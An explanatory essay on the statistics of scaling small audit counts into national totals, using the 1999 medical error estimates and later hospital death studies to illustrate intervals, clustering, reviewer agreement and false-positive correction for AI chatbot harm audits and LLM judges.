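# Estimating national harm totals from small audits: the 1999 medical error figures and AI harm rates

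## The 1999 estimate and how it was calculated

In November 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the National Academies, released *To Err Is Human*, which was published as a book in 2000. The report estimated that medical errors kill at least 44,000 and perhaps as many as 98,000 patients in American hospitals each year. The committee extrapolated these figures from two samples of hospital records, one from New York and one from Colorado and Utah. It applied the injury rates that researchers had found in those samples to the 33.6 million admissions to US hospitals in 1997.

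Within two weeks of the report's release, Congress had begun hearings and the president had ordered a government-wide study of the committee's recommendations, according to Lucian Leape's July 2000 article *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*. Leape, a Harvard physician, had helped to run the New York study and sat on the committee, so he was defending his own work. By the time his article appeared, critics had begun to challenge the estimate.

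Auditors of AI systems face the same arithmetic. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and judge that it harmed the user in three of them. The harm rate, meaning the share of a stated unit (here, conversations) in which a defined harm occurs, is 0.03%. If the service handles a billion conversations a month, the scaling factor, which is the population size divided by the sample size, is 100,000, and the three cases become an estimated 300,000 a month. The hospital estimate can help show when to believe such a figure, because the studies behind it were careful and because critics and defenders argued over almost every step in print.

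### The two record studies

Both research teams counted adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. In the committee's example, a patient with no history of allergies who reacts badly to an antibiotic has suffered an adverse event, though nobody made a mistake. If the patient's file recorded the allergy and nobody checked it, the reaction is a preventable adverse event, meaning one that reviewers attribute to an error. A negligent adverse event is a preventable one in which the care fell below what the law expects of an average qualified physician.

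Claims against doctors were surging in the mid-1980s, and the New York study began as research on malpractice. According to *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Studdert, Brennan and Thomas, 2000), the investigators wanted to know how often hospitals injure patients, especially through negligence, how well lawsuits match those injuries, and what the injuries cost. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) therefore took their concepts from tort law. They counted an injury only if it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

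New York's acute-care hospitals discharged 2,671,863 patients in 1984, excluding psychiatric patients and federal hospitals. The team randomly sampled records at 51 of these hospitals and finished reviewing 30,121. They took extra records from risky specialties such as neurosurgery to have enough cases there, then weighted the results to match the actual mix of specialties. They also returned to six hospitals to look for missing files, and found a lower rate of injury in those files than in the rest.

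Trained nurses and records analysts first checked every file for 18 warning signs, such as a death, an unplanned return to the operating room, an unusually long stay, or a letter that hinted at a lawsuit. They flagged 7,817 files. Two physicians then read nearly all of these independently and scored, on a scale that ran up to 6, how confident they were that medical care had caused an injury. A case counted if the scores averaged at least 4, which meant "more likely than not" but a close call. No physician read the 22,378 unflagged files, which were counted as free of harm.

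The physicians identified 1,278 adverse events, and the team used 1,133 of them. It excluded the rest because those injuries were discovered only after the sampled stay. To compensate, it kept injuries that were discovered during the sampled stay but came from earlier care, in a doctor's office or a previous hospital stay. These make up about 43% of the events used. The rate is therefore the share of stays in which an injury was discovered, which is close to but not the same as the share of stays that caused one.

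After weighting, 3.7% of stays had an adverse event. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.2% to 4.2%; a confidence interval is a range, computed from the sample, that allows for the luck of the draw and for no other error. Of the adverse events, 13.6% led to death, in the sense that the patient died at least partly because of the injury. Scaled up to the state, that made 98,609 adverse events and 13,451 deaths. (The likeness between 98,609 injuries in New York and 98,000 deaths nationwide is a coincidence, and a confusing one.)

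The figure for error comes from a companion paper, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991). Reviewers identified at least one error in 58% of adverse events, while only 28% met the team's test for negligence. The percentages differ because an error is not always negligent. For example, a surgeon who operates on what looks like a clear case of appendicitis and finds a healthy appendix has made an error of diagnosis without being negligent.

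Thomas, Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care*, repeated the New York study on 15,000 discharges from Colorado and Utah in 1992. They wanted to know whether New York was typical. They also hoped to prepare for a no-fault scheme that would compensate injured patients without a lawsuit, and chose some of the 28 hospitals for that reason. Studdert and colleagues describe several corrections to the method. Two investigators trained all the physicians, whereas in New York six directors had each trained their own reviewers. The training taught physicians not to let the severity of an injury influence their judgment of its cause. Investigators also checked a summary of every adverse event and removed those that did not fit the definition.

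The team finished reviewing 14,700 records. Adverse events occurred in 2.9% of stays in each state, close to the New York rate, but 6.6% of these events were fatal, about half the New York share. The investigators gave better care in the mountain states and better-trained reviewers as possible reasons for the difference, but could not rule out a fault in the method. The Institute of Medicine committee took its figure for the preventable share, 53%, from a separate paper on the costs of these injuries.

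Neither study was a pilot. The New York team had done its pilot work beforehand, and the full study employed more than 200 reviewers and cost about $4.7 million in 2000 dollars. But the number of deaths was small. Anderson (2000), in *Institute of Medicine Report*, put it at 180 for New York.

### The multiplication

The committee printed its two totals without any working, so a reader who wants the working has to rebuild it from the published percentages. The obvious route is a product of four numbers:

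$$\text{deaths from error} = \text{admissions} \times \text{adverse event rate} \times \text{fatal share} \times \text{preventable share}$$

| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| US admissions, 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Adverse event rate | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events, nationwide | 1,243,000 | 974,000 |
| Share of adverse events that were fatal | 13.6% | 6.6% |
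| Deaths from adverse events, nationwide | 169,000 | 64,000 |
| Preventable share | 58% | 53% |
| Deaths from error, nationwide | 98,000 | 34,000 |
| Total that the committee published | 98,000 | 44,000 |

For New York the product lands on the published number. For Colorado and Utah it falls 10,000 deaths short.

The shortfall undermines the committee's ranking of deaths from error above deaths from motor vehicle accidents (43,458) and breast cancer (42,297). A lower bound of 44,000 is slightly above both figures, but 34,000 is well below them. The comparison with road deaths was questionable even without the shortfall. Brennan and colleagues had cautioned in 1991 that many of the patients who died were already gravely ill, and that their deaths were not directly comparable in economic terms with those of car accident victims, who are generally younger and healthier.

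The committee's notes to the passage cite the American Hospital Association's statistics and the study papers, but don't show how it calculated 44,000. It may have used a different death rate. Thomas and colleagues also reported that 8.8% of *negligent* adverse events were fatal, and using 8.8% instead of 6.6% gives about 45,000. Or the committee may have mixed up the two studies' adverse event rates. In the summary that opens the chapter, it swapped them, giving 2.9% for New York and 3.7% for Colorado and Utah. Using 3.7% with the other Colorado and Utah figures gives about 43,500. But the same mistake would have cut the New York total to 77,000, so the committee would have to have made it only for Colorado and Utah.

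It seems more likely that the committee worked from a direct count of the deaths that reviewers blamed on error, instead of assuming that fatal injuries were as preventable as nonfatal ones. A total of 44,000 would then require reviewers in Colorado and Utah to have blamed error for about 68% of the deaths, compared with 53% of all adverse events. That is plausible, since reviewers in New York attributed 51% of fatal adverse events to negligence, but only 28% of all adverse events.

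The New York data allow a rough check. Leape wrote that negligent deaths were 88% of the deaths attributed to error. The 1991 estimate of 6,895 negligent deaths in the state therefore implies about 7,800 deaths from error, or 98,500 at the national scale. The direct count and the four-number product happen to agree in New York but may not in Colorado and Utah, though this is still a guess.

Other writers have reached different results from the same numbers. A commentary from the American Medical Association (AMA) derives 98,000 and 44,000 from the fatal shares alone, without adjusting for preventability, but that calculation actually gives 169,000 and 64,000. For all deaths from adverse events, preventable or not, Studdert and colleagues got "nearly 200,000" from the New York data and Leape got 180,000 in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001), compared with 169,000 in the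 table. All of these writers except the AMA's had worked on the studies themselves.

The preventable share was just as uncertain. Two months before the committee released its report, Leape and Berwick (1999) had put preventable deaths at over 120,000 a year, starting from the same 3.7% and 13.6%. That total implies a preventable share of about 70%. A few pages after the 58%, the committee's own chapter cites a later analysis of the New York cases in which 70% of adverse events seemed preventable. Without any further review of medical records, replacing 58% with 70% raises the national total by 20,000 deaths.

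Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, reviewed the cited studies and related papers and could not confirm the committee's totals. They found solid support for the adverse event rates of 2.9% and 3.7%. Support was less clear for the claim that about half of these events are preventable, because the original studies had not defined preventable adverse events and nobody had formally assessed whether reviewers could judge preventability reliably. The death totals had the weakest support. Sox and Woloshin called the methods behind the 98,000 figure highly subjective and could not identify the methods behind the 44,000 figure.

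Harold Sox, who had chaired several Institute of Medicine committees, said in an interview for Relias Media's *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report* that the committee behind the 1999 report should have published a precise description of how it calculated the numbers and what it assumed. He did not dispute the case for action, and said that the toll would be too high even at 4,400. His complaint about documentation seems right whatever the true number is. A table listing each input and its source would have let readers check whether the 10,000 deaths were really missing.

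### Did the reviewers judge error?

Troyen Brennan, lead author on the 1991 New York paper and an investigator in both studies, raised a more basic objection. He published a critique of the committee's report in April 2000, and according to the summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, he thought the figures were inflated. In a passage that the AMA commentary quotes, Brennan wrote that the physicians in these studies had not judged whether errors caused the injuries, and that "there is no evidence that such judgments can be made reliably." If he was right, the last factor in the multiplication had no reliable basis.

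Richardson, Bisgard and Berwick (2000), members of the committee, replied in August that this was wrong. They quoted the 1991 companion paper, on which Brennan was the second author. Reviewers in New York had to indicate whether each adverse event "could have been caused by a reasonably avoidable error", and an error meant a mistake in performance or thought. They added that the Colorado and Utah team had used similar methods.

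The committee members are right on the narrow point that the reviewers did answer a question about error, and 58% is a summary of their answers. But the question was only whether an avoidable error *could* have caused the injury, and Leape and colleagues say that reviewers applied their own criteria. They describe no confidence threshold for error like the score of 4 required for an adverse event. When the New York team had a second group re-review the flagged records at two hospitals, they compared judgements about adverse events and about negligence, but published no such comparison for error. The reply therefore does not refute Brennan's remark about reliability, which matches what Sox and Woloshin found.

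The 1999 committee also changed the meaning of the physicians' answers. In the 1991 study, which was mainly about negligence and lawsuits, physicians had said that an avoidable error might have caused an injury. The committee used those answers to state how many Americans die from errors. An AI company runs the same risk if its staff label conversations to enforce a usage policy and someone later scales up the labels to estimate how many users were injured. The labels can include conversations that hurt nobody and miss harmful ones that broke no rule.

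The calculation can therefore go wrong in several places. The sample may include too few deaths to estimate a rate reliably. Reviewers may disagree about what counts as an adverse event or an error. Some of the patients would have died anyway, and neither study had a control group to show how many. Hospitals in three states in 1984 and 1992 may not be representative of hospitals nationwide in 1997. Some injuries never appear in medical records, which would make the totals too low.

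## What a small count can support

The chatbot audit found three harmful conversations in 10,000, but a second sample of the same size might easily contain one, or five. Scaled up to a billion conversations, one would give an estimate of 100,000 cases a month, and five would give 500,000. Statisticians call this chance variation sampling error, and it is the easiest kind of error to calculate.

### Intervals for rare events

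Suppose reviewers find $x$ cases in $n$ records, each drawn independently. The estimated rate is $\hat p = x/n$, and the textbook 95% confidence interval, which comes from the binomial distribution, is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

When the harm is rare, $1-\hat p$ is close to 1. Dividing the margin by the estimate then leaves

$$\text{relative margin} \approx \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{x}}$$

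The percentage uncertainty in a rate depends on the number of cases found, not the number of records reviewed. Fourteen cases in 2,000 records and fourteen cases in 2 million give very different rates, but both rates are uncertain by the same percentage. A bigger sample reduces that percentage only because it turns up more cases, and halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases.

The textbook formula fails when the count is very small. For three cases it gives a range of −0.4 to 6.4, and nobody can find fewer than zero cases. A safer interval uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Its limits for the expected number of cases are

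$$\text{lower} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.025,\;2x} \qquad \text{upper} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.975,\;2x+2}$$

Here $\chi^2_{q,k}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $q$, and a spreadsheet can compute it. Dividing both limits by $n$ gives an interval for the rate, and multiplying both limits by the scaling factor gives an interval for the total.

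| Cases found | 95% interval for the expected count | Interval as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 3% to 557% |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 21% to 292% |
| 14 | 7.7 to 23.5 | 55% to 168% |
| 38 | 26.9 to 52.2 | 71% to 137% |
| 180 | 155 to 208 | 86% to 116% |
| 1,000 | 939 to 1,064 | 94% to 106% |

For the chatbot with three harmful conversations, the estimate of 300,000 a month has an interval from 62,000 to 877,000.

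### Clustering

These formulas assume that each record is a separate draw, but record reviews rarely work that way. The New York team first drew hospitals and then drew patients within them, and two patients in the same hospital share its surgeons, its habits and its problems. The second patient's file therefore adds less information than a file from a new hospital would. The usual correction is the design effect,

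$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of records per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between records in the same cluster. The interval widens by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$.

If the 30,121 New York records had been independent draws, the interval around the adverse event rate of 3.7% would have run from about 3.5% to 3.9%. Brennan and colleagues, who used software that allowed for the sampling design, published an interval of 3.2% to 4.2%, which is more than twice as wide. Their records therefore gave about as much information on the adverse event rate as 5,500 independent ones. The extra weight on risky specialties explains some of the loss, and differences between hospitals probably explain much of the rest. With about 590 records per hospital, a correlation below 0.01 between records from the same hospital would be enough to cause a loss of this size.

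Anderson reports in *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?* that adverse event rates ranged from 0.2% to 7.9% across the hospitals, and argues that this much variation makes it inappropriate to extrapolate the results to larger populations. That goes too far for New York State, because the team chose its hospitals at random and the published interval already reflects how much they varied. His argument is stronger against a national total, since hospitals in the other states had no chance of selection.

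In an AI audit, the clusters are usually users. If an audit covers 10,000 conversations, 20 from each of 500 users, with a correlation of 0.2 between conversations by the same user, the design effect is 4.8 and the interval should be 2.2 times as wide as the simple formula gives. When harms are rare, one user can account for all of them. If all three harmful conversations came from one person in distress, the auditor has found one case and should use the first row of the table. Similarly, running one test prompt ten times gives a good estimate of how the model handles that prompt but little information about how it handles others.

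### Anderson's 180 deaths

Richard Anderson, an oncologist who ran a malpractice insurance company, led his attack on the 1999 report with the small count. He wrote in early 2000 that the death totals were "not real numbers at all" because the 98,000 figure came from only 180 deaths among more than 30,000 patients.

Anderson gave no source for the 180 deaths, and the main New York paper doesn't give a raw count. Applying the paper's fatal share of 13.6% to the 1,133 events the team used gives 154 deaths, and applying it to all 1,278 events the physicians identified gives 174. These results make 180 plausible, but neither is a true count because the percentage is weighted. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* repeats "approximately 180 deaths", but this is Anderson's own company, so the number remains unconfirmed.

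Even if the estimate rests on only 180 cases, the relative margin would be 1.96/√180, or about 15%, assuming the cases are independent. That would put the national total between 84,000 and 112,000, so the small count alone does not discredit the estimate.

The real margin is wider, for two reasons. First, Anderson's 180 deaths are from adverse events of any kind, and only about 58% of them count towards the 98,000, so that figure rests on something like 90 to 105 deaths. Second, the sampling design adds uncertainty. Brennan and colleagues give the fatal share of adverse events a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so its 95% margin is about 25% of the estimate. They also published enough data to calculate a margin for deaths from negligence, which made up most of the deaths from error. Negligent adverse events occurred in 1.0% of stays (0.8% to 1.2%), and 25.4% of them were fatal, with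 a standard error of 4.2 points. Treating those two errors as independent gives a margin of nearly 40%. If that margin also holds for all deaths from error, the 98,000 becomes a range of roughly 60,000 to 135,000.

The committee should have printed a range like that, but the main weakness of the figure is uncertainty about whether the reviewers recognised medical error correctly and whether the patients would otherwise have lived. No number of extra records would have settled either question. Sampling error is a smaller problem, because it still leaves a toll in the tens of thousands and the New York team could have halved it by reviewing four times as many records. Leape, defending the estimate, named reliance on medical records and on physicians' own judgement as the serious weaknesses of his study, and did not mention its size.

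The lower total rests on fewer deaths, only about 28 according to the published percentages for Colorado and Utah, before any adjustment for weighting. That is still enough to show that the difference between the two studies isn't just luck. The fatal share in New York was twice as high, and sampling error would not often produce so wide a gap, even with a generous allowance for clustering. Anderson remarked mockingly that the two totals could just as plausibly mean that preventable deaths fell by 55% between 1984 and 1992. But the data aren't enough to distinguish a real fall from a change in how reviewers judged.

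Anderson's other main objection was about the reviewers' judgement. When a second team re-read some of the New York files, it found about the same number of adverse events but in partly different patients. Anderson compared relying on the matching totals to not caring whether a court convicts the innocent or the guilty, so long as the number of convictions matches the crime rate.

### The later, larger totals

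Anderson considered 180 deaths too few, and the totals that followed should have alarmed him more. *A New, Evidence-based Estimate of Patient Harms Associated with Hospital Care* (James, 2013) put deaths associated with preventable harm at no fewer than 210,000 a year, and at more than 400,000 after allowing for harms missing from the records. In 2016, Martin Makary and Michael Daniel estimated 251,454 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States.

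James combined four studies. In each, nurses searched records for specific clues, such as an order for an antidote, and physicians then judged the flagged cases. Two came from the inspector general of the US health department and covered patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. David Classen and colleagues studied three large referral hospitals, and Christopher Landrigan and colleagues studied ten hospitals in North Carolina. The intervals below treat every record as an independent draw, so they are, if anything, too narrow.

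| Study | Records | Deaths | Deaths per record (95% interval) | Share of serious events called preventable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, two counties | 278 | 3 | 1.1% (0.2% to 3.1%) | not assessed |
| Medicare, nationwide | 838 | 12 | 1.4% (0.7% to 2.5%) | 44% |
| Three referral hospitals | 795 | 9 | 1.1% (0.5% to 2.1%) | about 100% |
| North Carolina | 2,341 | 14 | 0.6% (0.3% to 1.0%) | 63% |

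The North Carolina study has the most deaths, 14. Scaled to the 34.4 million hospital discharges that James used, they become 206,000 a year, with an interval from 112,000 to 345,000. Those are deaths to which any adverse event contributed. If 63% were preventable, as for serious adverse events in general, the estimate is 130,000, with an interval from 71,000 to 217,000. According to Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, Landrigan and colleagues set out to learn whether care was getting safer and reported the deaths only in passing.

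James conceded that none of the four studies could support a national figure alone, and pooled them to get 38 deaths in 4,252 records, or 0.89%. Multiplying that rate by 34.4 million discharges and a preventable share of 69% gives 210,000 preventable deaths. If the 4,252 records were one random sample of American hospital stays, 38 deaths would put the national total between about 150,000 and 290,000.

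The four studies were not one random sample, and the result depends heavily on choices that this interval does not reflect. The death rate in the other three studies together was 1.26%, twice the rate in North Carolina, and chance alone would produce a gap like that only about one time in 40. So the pooled rate depends on how many records each team happened to read. Giving the four studies equal weight raises the total from 210,000 to about 250,000. The preventable share matters even more. James averaged 44%, 63% and 100%, but the 100% comes from Classen and colleagues, who did not assess preventability and stated their belief that all adverse events are preventable. Averaging the two measured shares lowers the total to about 164,000.

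James defended the estimate by arguing that the errors should offset each other. Medicare patients and referral hospitals ought to have death rates above the national average, while North Carolina, with its strong safety programme, ought to be below it, so the national rate should lie in between. This is a reasonable argument that the rate is between 0.6% and 1.4%, but it gives no reason to think the rate is near 0.89%.

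Makary and Daniel only took the plain average of four estimates, three from studies in the table and the fourth from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings. Shojania and Dixon-Woods objected that this was not a synthesis by any established method, and they were right. In a proper synthesis, researchers first check whether the studies measured the same harm in comparable patients. They then give more weight to the more precise results, and widen the final interval when the studies disagree by more than chance would explain. A plain average involves none of these steps and gives no interval. Reporting the result to six digits, as 251,454, implied a precision that no step of the calculation had.

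Makary and Daniel also cited James's earlier total as support for theirs, but the two calculations share three sources, which supplied 35 of James's 38 deaths. If the reviewers in North Carolina were too quick to blame a death on an adverse event, both totals are too high for the same reason. Agreement between the totals was close to guaranteed, so it is almost no evidence that either is right. AI companies could make the same mistake by treating two harm estimates as independent when both come from the same public set of chat logs or the same AI judge (a language model that labels outputs as harmful or not).

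### One death in 503 patients

An even smaller count produced a total of the same size. Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 279 studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*. They estimated that misdiagnosis leads to death in 0.2% of emergency department visits, which is about 250,000 deaths a year across 130 million visits.

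The 0.2% comes from one Canadian study, and the count is as small as critics alleged. In 2004 researchers enrolled adults from the high-acuity areas of two university emergency departments and followed up nearly all of them. Of 503 patients, ten suffered preventable harm from a diagnostic error, and one of them died of a tear in the aorta that doctors diagnosed too late. Newman-Toker and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.005% to 1.1% for the 0.2% death rate. ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, pointed out that this interval scales up to between 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths a year.

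The review's headline figures leave out this interval, which Newman-Toker and colleagues called implausibly wide. They replaced it with a "plausible range" of half to double the estimate, 0.1% to 0.4%. ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* says that one of the experts they consulted had told them before publication that any national extrapolation was a "fatal flaw" and should be removed. Ten emergency medicine organisations then protested in a joint letter that the total stems from a single study "in which a single patient died" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2022).

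Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) first replied with a general statement accepting that some of the critiques were fair and that the literature was imperfect. They answered the point about the single death in a January 2023 letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Freeman quotes in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*. They wrote that they had "triangulated data from multiple sources" before extrapolating, rather than relying on one death. According to the letter, two independent studies supported a rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, which would mean that misdiagnosis causes 6.7% of deaths after emergency visits, in line with autopsy studies. Kristen Panthagani, the physician whose article they were answering, replied that she had addressed those studies too.

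Outside evidence can justify a narrower interval, but most of the outside evidence here is just as thin. In a Swiss study, 8 of 93 admitted patients with a wrong initial diagnosis died, compared with 25 of 662 with a correct one. The reviewers calculated that this excess implies deaths in only 0.07% of all emergency visits if misdiagnosis kills only admitted patients. To reach 0.2%, they added deaths among patients who were sent home, using a Spanish study that found three deaths among 250 patients who came back within 72 hours and none among 250 who did not. They assumed that misdiagnosed patients who did not come back died at the same rate as misdiagnosed patients who did, or at half that rate. More than nine-tenths of the deaths they added are among patients who did not come back, the group in which the Spanish study found no deaths.

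They also cite Medicare records, which have the opposite problem. Of 10 million older patients sent home from emergency departments, 12,375 died within a week. That count has a sampling error under 2%, but it includes deaths from every cause, and nobody checked how many followed a misdiagnosis.

The autopsy comparison is the best check because it doesn't depend on the Canadian death. Multiplying the share of hospital deaths that involve a diagnostic error, about 8%, by the 3% death rate in the month after an emergency visit gives about 0.25% of visits. This assumes that the errors found at hospital autopsies are as common, and as deadly, among all deaths that follow an emergency visit. If Newman-Toker and colleagues trust that assumption, they could have published the autopsy calculation as their estimate and defended it. Instead, they presented the 0.2% as the result of a "high-quality"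 study, whose data are consistent with both 6,500 deaths and a million.

A later study at the same two Canadian hospitals found one death from misdiagnosis in 13,495 visits, far fewer than the 27 or so expected at a rate of 0.2%. Newman-Toker and colleagues reply that this study looked mainly at patients who returned within seven days, and so missed anyone who died at home or went elsewhere. It surely missed some deaths, but for the 0.2% rate to hold in those hospitals, it would have to have missed about 26 out of 27. The earlier study's restriction to sicker patients could explain part of the difference.

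### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no harm has an interval too. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent records contain no case is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. The usual two-sided interval puts only 2.5% on that side, which raises the 3 to 3.7. Newman-Toker and colleagues therefore give an upper limit of 1.5% for the 250 Spanish patients with no deaths, compared with 1.2% under the rule of three.

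Suppose a company runs 1,000 realistic tests on a chatbot and finds no harm. The rate of harm could still be 0.3%, or 3 million cases in a billion conversations. To show that there are probably fewer than 1,000 cases in that billion, the company would need a sample of 3 million conversations with no harm, unless it can justify a forecast based on near misses.

Clustering also weakens a finding of no harm. If the 1,000 conversations came from 50 users and harm is concentrated in particular users, the relevant sample size is closer to 50. The audit then can't rule out that 6% of users are susceptible to harm from the chatbot.

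## How reviewers and AI judges decide what counts as harm

Anderson objected to the New York total because a second team of reviewers picked out partly different patients. Whether the total is still reliable depends on how often the two teams disagreed and whether their mistakes cancelled out.

### Agreement between physicians

Percentage agreement flatters reviewers when harm is uncommon. Two reviewers who each pick 5% of the files at random will agree on about 90% of them, because both pass nearly everything. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which credits only the agreement beyond chance:

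$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of files on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Brennan and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence in the re-read New York files. If two reviewers find harm in the same share $r$ of the files, the chance that one confirms a case the other has named is $r + \kappa(1-r)$. Physicians found adverse events in about 16% of the files that reached them, so a second team would have confirmed about two-thirds of the first team's cases. They found negligence in about 4% of those files, and a second team would have confirmed only about a quarter of those cases.

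Anderson's comparison with a court fails here because a court has to get each verdict right, whereas a rate is correct as long as the false alarms equal the misses. But two teams with matching totals have shown only that they are equally strict. If both are too quick to blame the hospital, both totals are too high, and record review has no set of known correct answers that would reveal the error.

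Sox and Woloshin had noted that there was no such measure for preventability, the judgement that mattered most to the 1999 totals. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, two researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, were already studying how well reviewers agree about it.

### Hayward and Hofer's 111 deaths

Hayward and Hofer published *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* in July 2001. Fourteen specialists in internal medicine wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals, excluding patients receiving only comfort care. They rated how preventable each death was and estimated the patient's chances, with the best care, of leaving hospital alive and of living another three months with a clear mind.

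The share of deaths judged preventable depended heavily on the question. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. When Hayward and Hofer asked whether better care would have given patients three more months in good condition, and adjusted for a few extreme ratings that pulled up the average, the figure fell to 0.5%. That is a 45-fold difference from the highest figure, with the same doctors reading the same files. Agreement on preventability was also poor, with a reliability of 0.34 for two reviewers, where 1 is perfect.

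Hayward concluded that the 1999 report had overstated how much errors shorten lives, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), a trade-press summary. Newspapers went further and put the true toll at 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. Hayward distanced himself from the argument over totals in an interview for Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). He said that outright blunders were uncommon in the files, that most of the "errors" were difficult decisions about very sick patients, and that many were differences of opinion that most people would not call errors.

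Leape replied that September, and much of his criticism of the method holds up. The study used a convenience sample of elderly veterans at hospitals that had agreed to take part. Only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review, although the study was meant to show what happens when several doctors read the same file. He lists 59 deaths with one review, 33 with two and 29 with more, which adds up to 121, so the 59 should probably be 49. If so, the 29 deaths with more than two reviews received about 268 of the 383 reviews, roughly nine each, and provide most of the study's evidence on disagreement.

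The 0.5% is also less certain than it looks. Leape calculated that 6% of 111 is about seven patients, and pointed out that the three-month figure is a judgement about those seven. Seven deaths out of 111 gives an interval of about 2.5% to 13%, which doesn't include the uncertainty about how long the patients would have lived. Extra reviews make the average opinion about these patients more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few patients.

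Leape then argued that the study supported the original estimate. Its 6% was close to the 8% of hospital deaths that the New York study had attributed to error, and he suggested the headline "VA study confirms high estimate of deaths due to medical injury." This argument is much weaker, because he had just called the veterans "not a population from which to extrapolate to national estimates", and an unrepresentative sample can neither confirm nor refute a national figure. The match does show that doctors give similar answers to a similar question, but the percentages could also match if doctors in both studies tended to judge deaths preventable when they weren't.

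Leape suspected the opposite bias in the veterans' study. He wrote that the New York reviewers had "no 'axe to grind'", whereas doctors after 1999 knew the totals and wanted to believe that things were not so bad. Hayward said he had begun the study long before the 1999 report, which weakens this objection if the reviewers had also finished by then. Leape disagreed most deeply about whether a death should count for less because the patient was dying anyway. Better agreement between reviewers would not resolve that dispute, because it concerns cause and value.

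### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Errors of judgement are unlikely to cancel out when the harm is rare, because there are so many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a real case. Two numbers describe a reviewer's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the reviewer catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer correctly passes. If the true rate of harm is $\pi$, the rate that the reviewer reports is

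$$\text{apparent rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)$$

Suppose a chatbot harms users in 0.1% of conversations, and an AI judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% reads a million of them. The judge flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. It classifies about 99.5% of all conversations correctly, but 85% of its flags are false, and the apparent rate of harm is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate.

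An auditor who knows the two error rates can run the equation backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{apparent rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For an apparent rate of 0.59%, this correction returns exactly 0.1% when the inputs are right, but slightly wrong inputs can produce nonsensical results, as the table shows.

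| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate | Cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | −0.012% | −117,000 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.100% | 1.0 million |
| 90% | 99.6% | 0.212% | 2.1 million |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.113% | 1.1 million |
| 100% | 99.5% | 0.090% | 0.9 million |

An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity barely changes the estimated total, but an error of a tenth of a point in the specificity either doubles it or makes it negative. People would have to label about 19,000 harmless conversations to measure the specificity that precisely.

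The same arithmetic applies to the hospital totals. The New York reviewers blamed error for 8% of hospital deaths. If they missed no real cases but wrongly blamed error for 3% of the deaths it didn't cause, the true share would be 5.2%, and the national total would fall from 98,000 to about 63,000. If they also missed a fifth of the real cases, the total would be about 80,000. Nobody measured how often the reviewers made either mistake, so we can't tell which total is right, but a false-alarm rate of 3% is plausible for judgements with a reliability of 0.34.

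Every day, Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives. It normally reports the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards, and its rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate.

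Pinterest also samples risky content more heavily, which raises the share of violations in the sample six- to elevenfold, and then reweights the results. This reduces sampling error but not false positives, because reweighting restores them to their original share. Dobi and colleagues add that most of the false positives are borderline material rather than harmless pictures. These errors are less embarrassing but harder to remove, because two careful people may disagree about what counts as a violation.

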